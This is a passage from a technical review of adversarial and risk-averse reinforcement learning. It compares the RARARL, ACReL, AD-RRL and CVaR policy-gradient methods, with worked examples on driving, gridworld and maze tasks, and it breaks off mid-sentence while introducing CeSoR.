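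The table can't confirm this explanation. Moving from the plain adversary to RARARL makes the protagonist risk-averse and the adversary risk-seeking at the same time. The experiment doesn't test a risk-averse protagonist against an ordinary adversary, or an ordinary protagonist against a risk-seeking one. Either change might account for most of the gain from −1.0 to −0.1, and it is unknown whether the adversary's preference for uncertainty contributed anything.

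The test with random perturbations provides the best evidence for training with an adversary. Drivers trained against an adversary did better than drivers trained with random actions, even though the test repeats the second group's training conditions and should have favored them. The scores were −0.5 against −1.0 without the risk term, and −0.1 (RARARL) against −0.4 with it. Training against deliberate interference apparently also prepared drivers for accidental interference. The risk term helped more in this test than in the adversarial one, cutting the penalty by more than half in random training.

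When the drivers were tested without perturbation, training with random actions was enough to improve the ten-headed driver from −0.90 to −0.10. Training against an adversary without risk terms gave −0.30, which is better than undisturbed training but three times the penalty of training with random actions. RARARL's −0.08 is almost the same as the −0.09 and −0.10 of the two randomly trained drivers. For a car that will not face interference after training, this experiment gives no reason to prefer an adversary to random actions, and some reason to avoid an adversary without risk terms.

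### How far to trust the driving results

The table's scores don't show how often the cars crashed. Each step in which a car is stuck or damaged carries a penalty of 2.5, so RARARL's −0.1 would correspond to one such step in 25 episodes, and the plain adversary's −1.0 to ten. But ten separate crashes would give the same score as one car that stays stuck for ten steps. The single DQN's −4.0 is a larger penalty than one such step carries, so at least some of its episodes must have contained more than one.

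Pan and colleagues also label the measure "average best" catastrophe reward without explaining what the best is chosen from. It may be each method's best point during training. Selecting the best of several noisy scores makes every method look better than it is, especially erratic ones. It also hides periods of poor performance, which matter a great deal in a study of rare failures.

The paper doesn't report the number of random seeds or error margins for the table, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Without repeated runs, a difference such as −0.30 against −0.10 could come from one unlucky training run. The drop from −1.0 to −0.1 is less likely to be luck, but the paper doesn't give enough information to calculate how much less likely. Later driving research sometimes includes error margins. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a crash rate of 15.95% ± 1.30%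 for one adversarially trained policy.

The origin of the test adversary is also unclear. The paper describes it only as "a trained adversarial agent", while a 2018 extended abstract by Pan and colleagues, on an earlier version of the method, calls it "our trained adversarial agent". If it came from RARARL's own training, the RARARL driver had practised against it while the other five met it for the first time, and the −0.1 would partly measure familiarity. A held-out adversary, one that none of the drivers had met in training, would have settled the question. Pinto and colleagues came closer to this two years earlier when they trained a new adversary against each finished policy.

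The random test does not have this weakness, so it deserves more weight than the adversarial one, even though its results are less dramatic. It still covers only one track in one simulator, and a speedway has no pedestrians or junctions. Success there is weak evidence of safety on roads where most serious accidents involve other road users.

### Disagreement is not the same as danger

RARARL's variance measures how much the heads disagree about the average return. Risk-averse reinforcement learning more often penalizes the spread of the returns themselves, as *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes. The two quantities can lead to opposite decisions.

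Policy A from the first section earns 10 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the rest, with a mean of 4.9, while policy B always earns 4. The variance of A's returns is about 2,575, however long the agent has been learning. Suppose now that each of many heads estimates A's value by averaging its own separate set of $n$ episodes. The variance between their estimates is about $2{,}575/n$, which shrinks as data accumulate. With λ = 0.1, the protagonist's preference changes as follows:

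| Episodes per head | Typical variance between heads | Penalty | Adjusted value of A | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 2.6 | 2.3 | B |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 4.6 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.9 | A |

Beyond about 290 episodes per head, the agent chooses A despite the rare −500 because little uncertainty remains about A's average return. An agent that penalized the variance of returns with the same λ would subtract 257 from A's value at every stage and always choose B.

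*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that treats risk and uncertainty separately. It penalizes the spread of outcomes and uses disagreement between networks to decide where to explore. In the test, a path along a cliff leads to a goal, and wind knocks the agent off the ledge with a probability of 5%. The ledge has an average return of 4.8, while a safe detour always returns 4. The agent learned to take the detour, while a version without the penalty kept using the ledge and falling. An agent that penalized only disagreement would probably end up on the ledge too, once it had walked there often enough for its networks to agree on 4.8.

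By this account, the variance is more useful to the adversary than to the protagonist. An adversary that seeks disagreement tries attacks whose effects it has not yet learned, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. "Risk-seeking" is a slightly misleading name, because an unfamiliar action may be harmless. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) notes that learning can reduce the disagreement within an ensemble, so the bonus also fades during training. After enough experience, a RARARL adversary should behave much like one that only minimises the protagonist's reward.

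Avoiding disagreement leads the protagonist to avoid unfamiliar situations. This could well have reduced crashes in TORCS, where a car that stays on familiar parts of the road also stays away from the walls. Avoiding disagreement would help less against a familiar danger, such as a bend where the car skids once in a thousand laps for reasons the driver can't observe.

Ensemble variance can also fail as a measure of ignorance. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines a closely related DQN ensemble and points out that nobody has shown, in theory or by experiment, that its uncertainty estimates shrink as data accumulate. A finite ensemble also doesn't guarantee meaningful estimates for extreme states, such as the one a car is likely to be in when it is about to crash.

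RARARL's heads share most of their network, which adds to the problem. If the shared layers produce nearly the same 512 numbers for a wall as for open road, all ten heads receive the same misleading input and may agree on a wrong value. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, prove that when an ensemble uses its lowest estimate, an error common to all heads does not widen the gap between that estimate and the mean. They also treat ensemble variance as a signal that depends on how the ensemble was built, rather than as a pure measure of ignorance.

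### Is the game still zero-sum?

Pan and colleagues state that setting $\lambda_A=\lambda_P=\lambda$ makes the game zero-sum. One can check this by adding the two modified values for the same situation. If the players' ordinary values cancel, so that $Q_A=-Q_P$, what remains is

$$\hat{Q}_P+\hat{Q}_A=\lambda\left(\mathrm{Var}_i[Q_A^i]-\mathrm{Var}_i[Q_P^i]\right)$$

This is zero only if both ensembles have the same amount of internal disagreement. That is unlikely, because they learn from separate experience, and the adversary starts 550,000 steps later and then acts a tenth as often. In states that the protagonist knows well and the adversary has hardly seen, the adversary can collect a large bonus without reducing the protagonist's reward.

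The 2018 version was further from zero-sum. It used a λ of 0.1 for the protagonist and 1 for the adversary, so the two risk terms would not have cancelled even with identical ensembles. Losing the zero-sum property may matter little in practice, since the guarantees for zero-sum games do not cover neural networks anyway. But it lets a RARARL adversary gain reward from behaviour that is strange without being harmful to the protagonist, which a strictly zero-sum adversary cannot do.

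### Later uses of ensemble disagreement

There seems to be no independent replication of the TORCS results. The closest work is *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021), which extends the approach to trading a single stock in a simulator that replays real market data. Its method, RA3-Q, keeps the risk-averse protagonist, the risk-seeking adversary and the ensemble variance. It also passes each learning update through an exponential utility function, which makes the protagonist weigh disappointments more heavily than equally large pleasant surprises. This second kind of risk aversion remains when the ensemble's estimates agree, so it addresses the problem with policy A.

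Gao and colleagues compared RA3-Q with a similar agent trained without an adversary, using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit relative to its variability. When an adversary interfered in the test, RA3-Q scored 0.93 and the other agent 0.53. With traders that acted at random instead, the scores were 1.07 and 0.95. The adversary came from RA3-Q's own training, so familiarity may explain why RA3-Q's advantage was more than three times as large in the first test. The gain against random traders is more trustworthy, but modest. The Sharpe ratio is also a poor measure of rare losses, because it reduces the distribution to its average and spread. Gao and colleagues add that RARARL has no guarantee of convergence, and neither does RA3-Q. They prove convergence for another of their algorithms, but only under assumptions that they expect real markets to violate.

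More recent work casts doubt on whether the protagonist should subtract disagreement at all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, gave both players five value networks and *added* the disagreement to the estimates, with a weight that falls from 1 at the start of training to about 0.19 at the end:

$$Q_{\text{ensemble}}=\bar{Q}+\beta(n)\,\sigma_Q,\qquad \beta(n)=0.85\,e^{-3n/N}+0.15$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation across the networks, $n$ is the current training round and $N$ is the total number of rounds. The protagonist is therefore more adventurous early in training than later. Unlike RARARL, UACER uses the adjusted values in the learning updates as well as in choosing actions.

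On four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, this version did better than three pessimistic alternatives. Two subtracted the disagreement, one with a weight that fell over time and the other with a weight that rose, and the third used the lowest of the five estimates. Wu and colleagues argue that a protagonist under attack already struggles to learn, and that pessimism makes it undervalue good actions. When they trained a new adversary against each finished policy, UACER's hopping robot earned an average of 97, compared with 14 for RARL.

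These results do not refute RARARL. Wu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and they measured only average returns, on robots that can fall over and try again in the next episode. But the results do show that caution about unfamiliar actions can lower average returns. The TORCS table would not reveal such a loss, because it has only a single column of catastrophe scores for each test.

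The bus simulations of Zhang and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, although they involve no adversary. An agent decides how long buses should wait at stops, and its ten value networks learn from data with a lot of random noise from passengers and traffic. Learning from the lowest of the ten estimates led the agent to undervalue its actions by an average of 673 points. Learning from the mean led it to overvalue them by an average of 16 points and improved the return in all three training runs.

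In their 2026 method, RACER, Wu and colleagues treat disagreement between a player's two value networks as a fault to correct. An adversary's attacks can make the networks' estimates differ widely, and because the learning updates use the lower estimate, a large gap makes the player systematically too pessimistic. RACER therefore penalizes the squared difference between the estimates, scaled to the size of the values. It measures danger from the robot's physical state rather than from disagreement, for example by how low the torso is, and weakens the adversary's attacks when the danger is high. This measure works even in familiar situations, but the designer must know in advance what a failure looks like. The disagreement penalty would combine badly with RARARL's risk term, because networks trained to agree provide less information about where the agent is ignorant.

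## Is training against a limited adversary the same as being averse to risk?

RARARL makes its players risk-averse or risk-seeking by adding a term to their values, but a protagonist can also become risk-averse without that term. Suppose the protagonist maximises only its average return and trains against an adversary that can make bad luck more frequent, up to a fixed limit. With the right kind of limit, the protagonist's best policy is the one with the highest CVaR. The proof depends on assumptions that deep reinforcement learning often breaks.

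### Making bad luck more likely

CVaR at level α, the average over the worst fraction α of episodes, is also the lowest mean an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the possible returns, provided that it multiplies none of them by more than 1/α. This is the dual form of CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi R]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

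Here $\xi$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. Since the new probabilities must still add up to one, the adversary can make bad outcomes more likely only by making good ones less likely. It does the most damage by applying the largest allowed factor to the worst outcomes, starting with the very worst, until their new probabilities add up to one.

For policy A from the first section, an adversary with a budget of 20 can raise the probability of the −500 crash from 1% to 20%. The mean is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500 = −92, which is A's CVaR at 5%. Other budgets give other levels:

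| Budget | CVaR level | Crash probability | Mean of policy A | Mean of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 4.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | −0.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | −92 | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | −500 | 4 |

Policy B has no bad outcome for the adversary to make more likely, and the adversary can't create one, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar set of permitted changes, called a risk envelope, for every "coherent" risk measure, a class that includes CVaR.

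### One budget for a whole episode

Real episodes contain many chance events, and an adversary can interfere with each of them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let it multiply the probability of each transition by a factor $\delta_t$. The product of these factors along any possible episode must not exceed the budget $\eta$:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta$$

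For a fixed policy, they prove that the worst average the adversary can cause is the CVaR at level $1/\eta$.

Suppose policy A crashes only if the car skids and then hits the wall. The car has a 10% chance of skidding, and a skidding car has a 10% chance of hitting the wall. An adversary with a budget of 20 might raise the chance of a skid fivefold, to 50%, and the chance of an impact fourfold, to 40%. It could instead make the skid certain and double the chance of an impact. Both plans crash the car in 20% of episodes.

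Many other methods limit the adversary separately at each step, which allows far more damage than it seems to. If the adversary can at most double the probability of an outcome at each step, it can make a ten-step sequence of bad luck 1,024 times as likely, which is more than CVaR at 0.1% would allow. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier result by Osogami that such limits amount to applying a risk measure again at every step, which they consider very conservative. According to Godbout and colleagues, per-step limits are also hard to set, because large ones produce timid policies and small ones produce fragile policies.

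A budget per episode has a clear meaning, but it suits isolated bad luck better than a persistent error in the simulator. If a skid is twice as likely in reality as in the simulator at each of ten bends, a drive with ten skids is over a thousand times as likely, which a budget of 20 does not cover.

### The ACReL game

Godbout and colleagues turned this result into a training method, adversarial CVaR reinforcement learning (ACReL), in which the adversary is a neural network that learns. At each step, the protagonist chooses an action. The adversary then sees the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget $\eta_t$, and chooses a factor for each state, none larger than $\eta_t$. The environment draws the next state from the changed probabilities, and the budget becomes

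$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}$$

The rewards are zero-sum, as in RARL.

In the skid example, raising the chance of a skid from 10% to 50% lowers the chance of no skid from 90% to 50%, a factor of about 0.56. If the car skids, the adversary's budget falls from 20 to 4. If it doesn't, the budget rises to 36. The adversary gains budget only when its attempt to cause trouble fails. The CVaR level for the rest of the episode is the reciprocal of the budget, so it is 25% after a skid and 2.8% without one. Weighted by the original probabilities of 10% and 90%, these levels average 5%, the level at the start.

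The main result is that at the equilibrium of the game, the protagonist maximises CVaR at level $\alpha=1/\eta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R^{\eta}(\pi,\nu)\right]=\max_{\pi}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}\left[R(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's, and $R^{\eta}$ is the return when the adversary starts with budget $\eta$. A designer who cares about the worst 4% of episodes therefore sets the budget to 25. RARL's cap on force can't be converted into a percentage of episodes in this way.

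Neural networks seldom reach an exact equilibrium, so Godbout and colleagues also prove a bound for approximate ones. If the protagonist's average return against its worst adversary is within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value, its CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For a policy like A and a budget of 20, one point of CVaR corresponds to about one crash in 10,000 episodes. But the bound applies to returns against the worst possible adversary. A weaker adversary lowers returns less, so returns during training tend to overstate the CVaR.

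The method updates the adversary twice for each protagonist update to keep the adversary close to its best reply. Both agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to a policy. If the adversary proposes factors above its remaining budget, the method moves them all proportionally towards 1 until the largest fits.

### The lava test

Godbout and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where an agent must get around a strip of lava to reach a goal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 for falling into the lava, and loses 0.035 for each step. An episode lasts at most 40 steps. On 10% of steps, the agent moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose, so the shortest route, along the edge of the lava, is also the most dangerous.

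The experiments used budgets of 1, 25 and 100, which correspond to CVaR at 100%, 4% and 1%. If each of three wrong directions has a probability of 3.3%, a budget of 25 can raise the probability of one of them to 83%. A budget of 100 can make one wrong move certain and more than triple the probability of another at a different step.

The rival method, IQN-CVaR, learns the whole distribution of returns and chooses actions based on its worst outcomes. Both methods trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds per level. A planning algorithm from Chow and colleagues provided reference routes, which were assumed to be optimal.

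Both methods kept further from the lava as the CVaR level fell. At 100% and 1%, both were slightly more cautious than the reference, while at 4% ACReL was closer to the reference than IQN-CVaR was. The researchers compared routes with the random moves switched off. They did not compare measured CVaRs or how often agents fell into the lava. The test therefore shows that a larger budget makes the agent more cautious, but it is weaker evidence that the caution matches the intended level.

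The adversary learned to use its budget sensibly. It was most active at the start, where the agent is close to the lava. With a larger budget, it also eased off in the safe part of the grid, which let it recover some budget for an attack near the goal.

Some runs failed. The table shows how many of the ten runs at each level ended with an agent that walked to a wall and stayed there:

| Method | 100% | 4% | 1% |
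|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

ACReL failed in 4 of 30 runs. IQN-CVaR failed in 14, or in 7 when it trained for twice as long. A run of 5 million steps took about three hours with ACReL and one hour with IQN-CVaR, so ACReL's advantage is smaller for the same computing time. The researchers attribute the failures partly to the difficulty of exploration, because an agent that sees only its coordinates must first find the goal by chance.

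The failure count excludes runs in which the agent learned to walk straight into the lava. Godbout and colleagues classify only the agents that stand at a wall for 40 steps as failures, because waiting gives the lowest return (−1.4, compared with −1.07 for walking into the lava). That follows from the reward function, but it is an odd standard for a method meant to prevent catastrophes. CVaR averages the worst returns, so optimizing it helps prevent catastrophes only if the reward function ranks them among the worst outcomes.

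### What the proof assumes

The adversary needs random transitions whose probabilities it can read and change. A gridworld can supply these, but many simulators return a single next state without listing the alternatives. ACReL can run with other kinds of disturbance, though Godbout and colleagues note that it then loses its guarantee. Even with full access, the adversary can only reweight events the simulator already contains, so it can't add pedestrians to a simulator that has none, however large its budget.

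Both networks must also be expressive enough to represent the best policies. If the adversary's network can't find the most damaging use of a budget of 100, the protagonist trains for a milder risk level than 1%. Even on a small grid, early experiments failed when the adversary had to handle the probabilities of all possible next states, so the researchers gave it only the probabilities of the four moves.

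The equilibrium result does not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. To show that it will, Godbout and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, and infer that the expected return is convex in the protagonist's policy and concave in the adversary's. The standard theorem requires the opposite curvature when the protagonist maximises. This may be a sign error, but the smoothness assumption fits lava poorly anyway, and the researchers concede that assuming convexity is restrictive. The best evidence that the training works is therefore the experiment, including its failed runs.

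The last restriction is that the protagonist ignores history. In the skid example, the CVaR level for the rest of the drive depended on whether the car had skidded. Two cars at the same place and speed may therefore need different amounts of caution, but a policy that uses only the current state must treat them the same. ACReL finds the best CVaR among such policies, and Godbout and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with memory may do better.

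### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Chow and colleagues also used the dual form to search for the best policy. Their dynamic program works backwards from the end of an episode, picking the best action in each state, and treats the current CVaR level as part of the state. It was supposed to find the best policy for every level at once, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return the wrong answer, however finely it divides the range of levels. Computing the CVaR of a fixed policy still works.

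A small example shows the difference. Half of all episodes start on a safe road that always returns 4. The other half start at a junction, where turning left always returns 3 and turning right returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. CVaR at the 50% level is the average return over the worst half of episodes. If the agent turns left, it is 3. If the agent turns right, the worst half consists equally of 0s and 4s, so the CVaR is 2. Turning left is therefore the best policy by this measure.

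The dynamic program gives a value of about 3.29, which no policy can achieve, because the program lets the agent choose a turn after learning how much of its budget of 2 the adversary has spent. In real use, the agent has no adversary to react to and must choose a turn in advance. In the program, if the adversary spends its whole budget on sending the car to the junction, the agent turns right and averages 5. If the adversary saves its budget to make the right turn go badly, the agent turns left. The adversary's best compromise is to send the car to the junction 71% of the time, which gives 3.29.

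*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examines the source of the error and shows that even evaluation can fail if a policy depends on the running CVaR level. The program then leaves out some attacks, because they would change the level and with it the action the program assumes. Any resulting error makes the computed value too high. Evaluation is exact for policies that depend only on the state.

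Godbout and Durand also prove that, in some problems, no single level-dependent policy is optimal for every starting level. In their example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with a running level of 50%, but each requires a different action. They recommend training a separate policy for each level.

ACReL mostly avoids these problems because its proof relies only on the evaluation result, its protagonist never sees the remaining budget, and each run has one starting level. Adding the budget to the protagonist's inputs could reintroduce the error, even though it would seem a natural improvement. The refutation affects the lava test because the supposedly optimal routes came from Chow and colleagues' planning method. Those routes may well be optimal on such a simple grid, but the method does not guarantee it.

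Another problem arises when the protagonist chooses its actions at random, as PPO agents do during training. Suppose the agent at the junction turns left with probability 6/7. ACReL's adversary can change what happens after each turn but not the agent's own random choice. Against the best adversary, this policy averages 3.29, so it scores higher in the game than always turning left. Its true CVaR is only 2.86, because CVaR includes the risk of an unlucky turn. Chow and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, and the equation $\alpha=1/\eta$ is not exact without that restriction. It would be exact again if the adversary could also use its budget to change the agent's random choices.

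### Penalizing the adversary instead of capping it

A similar equivalence holds for an adversary that may change probabilities as much as it likes but pays for doing so. The corresponding measure is entropic risk, which weights returns exponentially. With $\lambda$ for the degree of risk aversion, $P$ for the original probabilities and $Q$ for the adversary's,

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-\lambda R}\right]=\min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

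KL is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives this dual form. A small $\lambda$ makes changes expensive and leaves the mean almost unaffected, while a large one makes them cheap. For policy A:

| $\lambda$ | Adversary's crash probability | Entropic risk of policy A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.05% | 4.8 |
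| 0.001 | 1.65% | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 62% | −87 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −454 |

This adversary responds to the severity of a failure as well as its rank. If the crash carried a penalty of 5,000 instead of 500, the adversary with $\lambda$ = 0.001 would raise its probability to about 60%. A CVaR adversary with a budget of 20 would still raise it only to 20%. Entropic risk can give weight to very severe failures even when they are rare, but the results depend heavily on $\lambda$ and the scale of the rewards.

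A designer can also cap the relative entropy instead of penalizing it. With a cap of $\log(1/\alpha)$, the worst mean is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), one of the measures that Hau and colleagues study. At $\alpha = 5\%$, this adversary can raise policy A's crash probability to about 77%, which gives an EVaR of −382, compared with a CVaR of −92. The same $\alpha$ can therefore mean very different degrees of caution under the two measures.

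Entropic risk is easier to use over many steps than CVaR. The relative entropy of a whole episode is the expected sum of the relative entropies at each step, so the adversary's penalty can be applied at each step without tracking a remaining budget. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that dynamic programming therefore works, and that an optimal policy remains optimal from any later point. CVaR lacks this property. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the link between penalized adversaries and risk aversion to a wider class of convex risk measures, applied step by step.

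Risk can also come from not knowing the environment. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies entropic risk to a policy's *expected* cost under an unknown parameter, which yields a penalized adversary that chooses among models. Like the CVaR that Pinto and colleagues started from, this protects against a bad environment but not against a rare crash in an ordinary one.

In linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, the relative-entropy penalty becomes a penalty on physical force. Shifting the mean of the noise by $w$ incurs a penalty of $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A sideways push of 2 newtons therefore incurs a penalty of 2 at a site where the wind force has a standard deviation of 1 newton, but only 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2 newtons. Unlike RARL's fixed cap, this penalty reflects how common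 strong gusts are.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) explains that the controller that minimises the exponential cost also wins the zero-sum game of H-infinity control, in which a penalty applies to the size of the disturbance. This controller also keeps the system stable under model errors up to a known size. Beyond a certain degree of risk aversion, no controller can keep the cost finite.

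*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner without a model of such a system can find this controller from a finite number of samples. These guarantees are stronger than ACReL's but apply only to linear systems.

### Generating bad episodes with a diffusion model

ACReL needs access to the simulator's probabilities. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) avoids this with AD-RRL, a method that learns a diffusion model of whole episodes and steers it towards bad ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible episode remains. At each step, AD-RRL nudges the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The policy then trains on the generated episodes, collects new experience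 in the real environment, and the cycle repeats.

For a target level α, the CVaR dual requires that the nudges make no episode more than 1/α times as likely as before. The method divides this limit among the denoising steps, not the episode's time steps. With 100 denoising steps and α = 5%, the total limit is a factor of 20, so each step may contribute a factor of about 1.03 (1.03^100 ≈ 20).

This keeps the adversary from being too strong, but it may still be too weak. Sampling exactly from the worst 5% would require knowing where that group begins. Foffano and colleagues instead use an exponential weight to favor low returns, as the entropic adversary does. The resulting attack can be milder than the worst one permitted, so the average return over the generated episodes may be higher than the true CVaR. Errors in the learned model add uncertainty.

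AD-RRL was trained on five MuJoCo tasks for 1.5 million steps with fixed physics, then tested with different masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. Its average return usually matched or beat those of rival methods. With unchanged physics, it had the best average on three tasks and tied for the best on the pendulum. On Hopper, it scored slightly below PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it builds on (3,280 against 3,347). On Walker, it scored 4,358 against PolyGRAD's 3,489.

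These are averages, so they are better evidence of robustness to changed physics than of protection against rare failures. AD-RRL also lost performance on some tasks when the physics changed drastically, though it still did better than the other methods. Foffano and colleagues suspect that its generated episodes stay too close to what is plausible in the training environment. Limiting how much more likely each episode can become has this effect by design, because episodes that had zero probability before the change still have zero probability after it.

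## How does a risk-averse agent avoid learning only from its failures?

A limited adversary makes an agent risk-averse by making bad luck more frequent. An agent can also optimise CVaR without an adversary, by training only on its worst episodes. This approach is more common, but an agent that learns only from its failures can miss the strategies that would have avoided them.

### Training on the worst episodes

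Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, introduced the standard method, the CVaR policy gradient. A policy gradient uses a batch of episodes to estimate how a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the objective, then moves the parameters in the direction of improvement. For CVaR, the agent runs $N$ episodes and keeps the worst $\alpha N$. Let $R_i$ be the return of episode $i$, and let $\hat q$ be the return at the edge of the worst group, which is an estimate of the VaR. The gradient is approximately

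$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The inner sum is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. Its weight, $R_i-\hat q$, is negative or zero, so each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, especially when the return is far below $\hat q$. Unlike ACReL, this method doesn't need the simulator's transition probabilities.

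Learning only from the worst episodes takes a lot of data. Suppose an agent follows policy A from the first section, which earns −500 in 1% of episodes and 10 in the rest. With α = 5%, the agent keeps the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 400 and discards the rest. On average, four of those 20 are crashes and the other 16 earned 10. Since $\hat q$ is also 10, those 16 have a weight of zero, and the agent learns from only four of the 400 episodes. About 2% of batches contain no crash, so the agent learns nothing from them.

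Greenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent could sample directly from the worst fraction α of its episodes, the variance of its gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value. At α = 5%, the variance would be at least 20 times smaller.

### Blindness to success

Discarding the best episodes also hides good strategies from the agent, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". The agent can stop learning completely if many of the worst episodes have exactly the same return, as happens when a robot never leaves its starting point.

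They define a β-tail barrier as a policy whose worst fraction β of returns are all equal. If β is larger than α, the episodes that the agent keeps normally all have a return equal to $\hat q$, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch then comes from the same distribution, and the same thing happens again.

The agent can escape only if a batch happens to contain fewer than $\alpha N$ episodes from the barrier, so that $\hat q$ rises above it. The probability of this happening at least once in $n$ updates is at most

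$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With α = 5%, β = 25% and batches of 400, a batch contains 100 barrier episodes on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The bound on the probability of escape is about 0.00000001, even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because the share of barrier episodes varies less from batch to batch.

The bound is informative only when the barrier is clearly wider than α. With β = 10% and the same batch size, the bound exceeds 1 after eight updates. It also requires identical returns within the tail. If they vary, the agent can learn to avoid the worst of them, but it still ignores its successes.

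### The Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze shows how this happens. The agent starts in the lower left of an 8 × 8 maze and earns 16 points for reaching the goal. It loses one point for each step, up to 32 points, and random noise disturbs each move.

A guard is on the short route in 20% of episodes and charges 32 points on average, so the agent loses an average of only 6.4 points per crossing. But the charges follow an exponential distribution, and the worst 5% of crossings are those with a charge above 32 × ln 4 ≈ 44 points. In such a distribution, charges above any threshold exceed it by 32 points on average, so the agent loses about 76 points on average in these crossings, which is why the detour has the better CVaR.

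In the experiment, about 70% of the first training episodes reached the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one. The CVaR agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and long-route episodes rose to as much as 50% of a batch. None was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never trained on them. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent met no guard and never reached the goal. These all scored −32, so the gradient disappeared. In one later batch, about 90% of episodes were like this.

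The 32-point limit keeps the penalty for wandering around fairly small, but it can't be the whole reason agents fail to learn to reach the goal. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) removed the limit in *Return Capping*, so an agent that failed to reach the goal kept losing points for up to 161 steps. Even so, none of their six runs with the standard method learned to reach the goal. A version using PPO learned the detour in two of six runs and the short route in one, and failed to reach the goal in the other three.

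### Critics that learn the whole distribution

Another way to train a risk-averse agent is to give it a distributional critic, a network that estimates the whole distribution of returns after each action instead of only the mean. The critic commonly estimates a set of quantiles, such as the returns that the agent falls below 5%, 15% and 25% of the time, each trained with a different lopsided penalty. For the 5% quantile, an estimate that is one point too high is penalized 19 times as much as one that is one point too low, so the average penalty is smallest when 5% of returns lie below the estimate. Averaging the lowest quantiles gives an approximate CVaR for each action.

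The simplest way to use such a critic is to train it normally and then choose the actions with the highest CVaR. But the learned distributions assume that the agent will continue to act as it did in training. Once it chooses differently, they no longer describe its future. A more consistent method uses the CVaR to choose actions during training too. Greenberg and colleagues tested both in the Guarded Maze, alongside their own method, CeSoR:

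| Method | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional critic, maximising the mean | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR during training | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The consistent critic got the same score as the CVaR policy gradient. A critic learns from every episode, but its lowest quantiles give little weight to high returns, and those quantiles determine the agent's actions. In Godbout and colleagues' lava test, the IQN-CVaR agents that walked to a wall and stayed there may have had the same problem.

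### Hard conditions and gradual caution

An episode can go badly because conditions were hard or because the agent chose badly. The CVaR policy gradient treats both alike. CeSoR, short for Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation, instead looks for hard conditions while still letting the agent learn from good choices. Each update works as follows:

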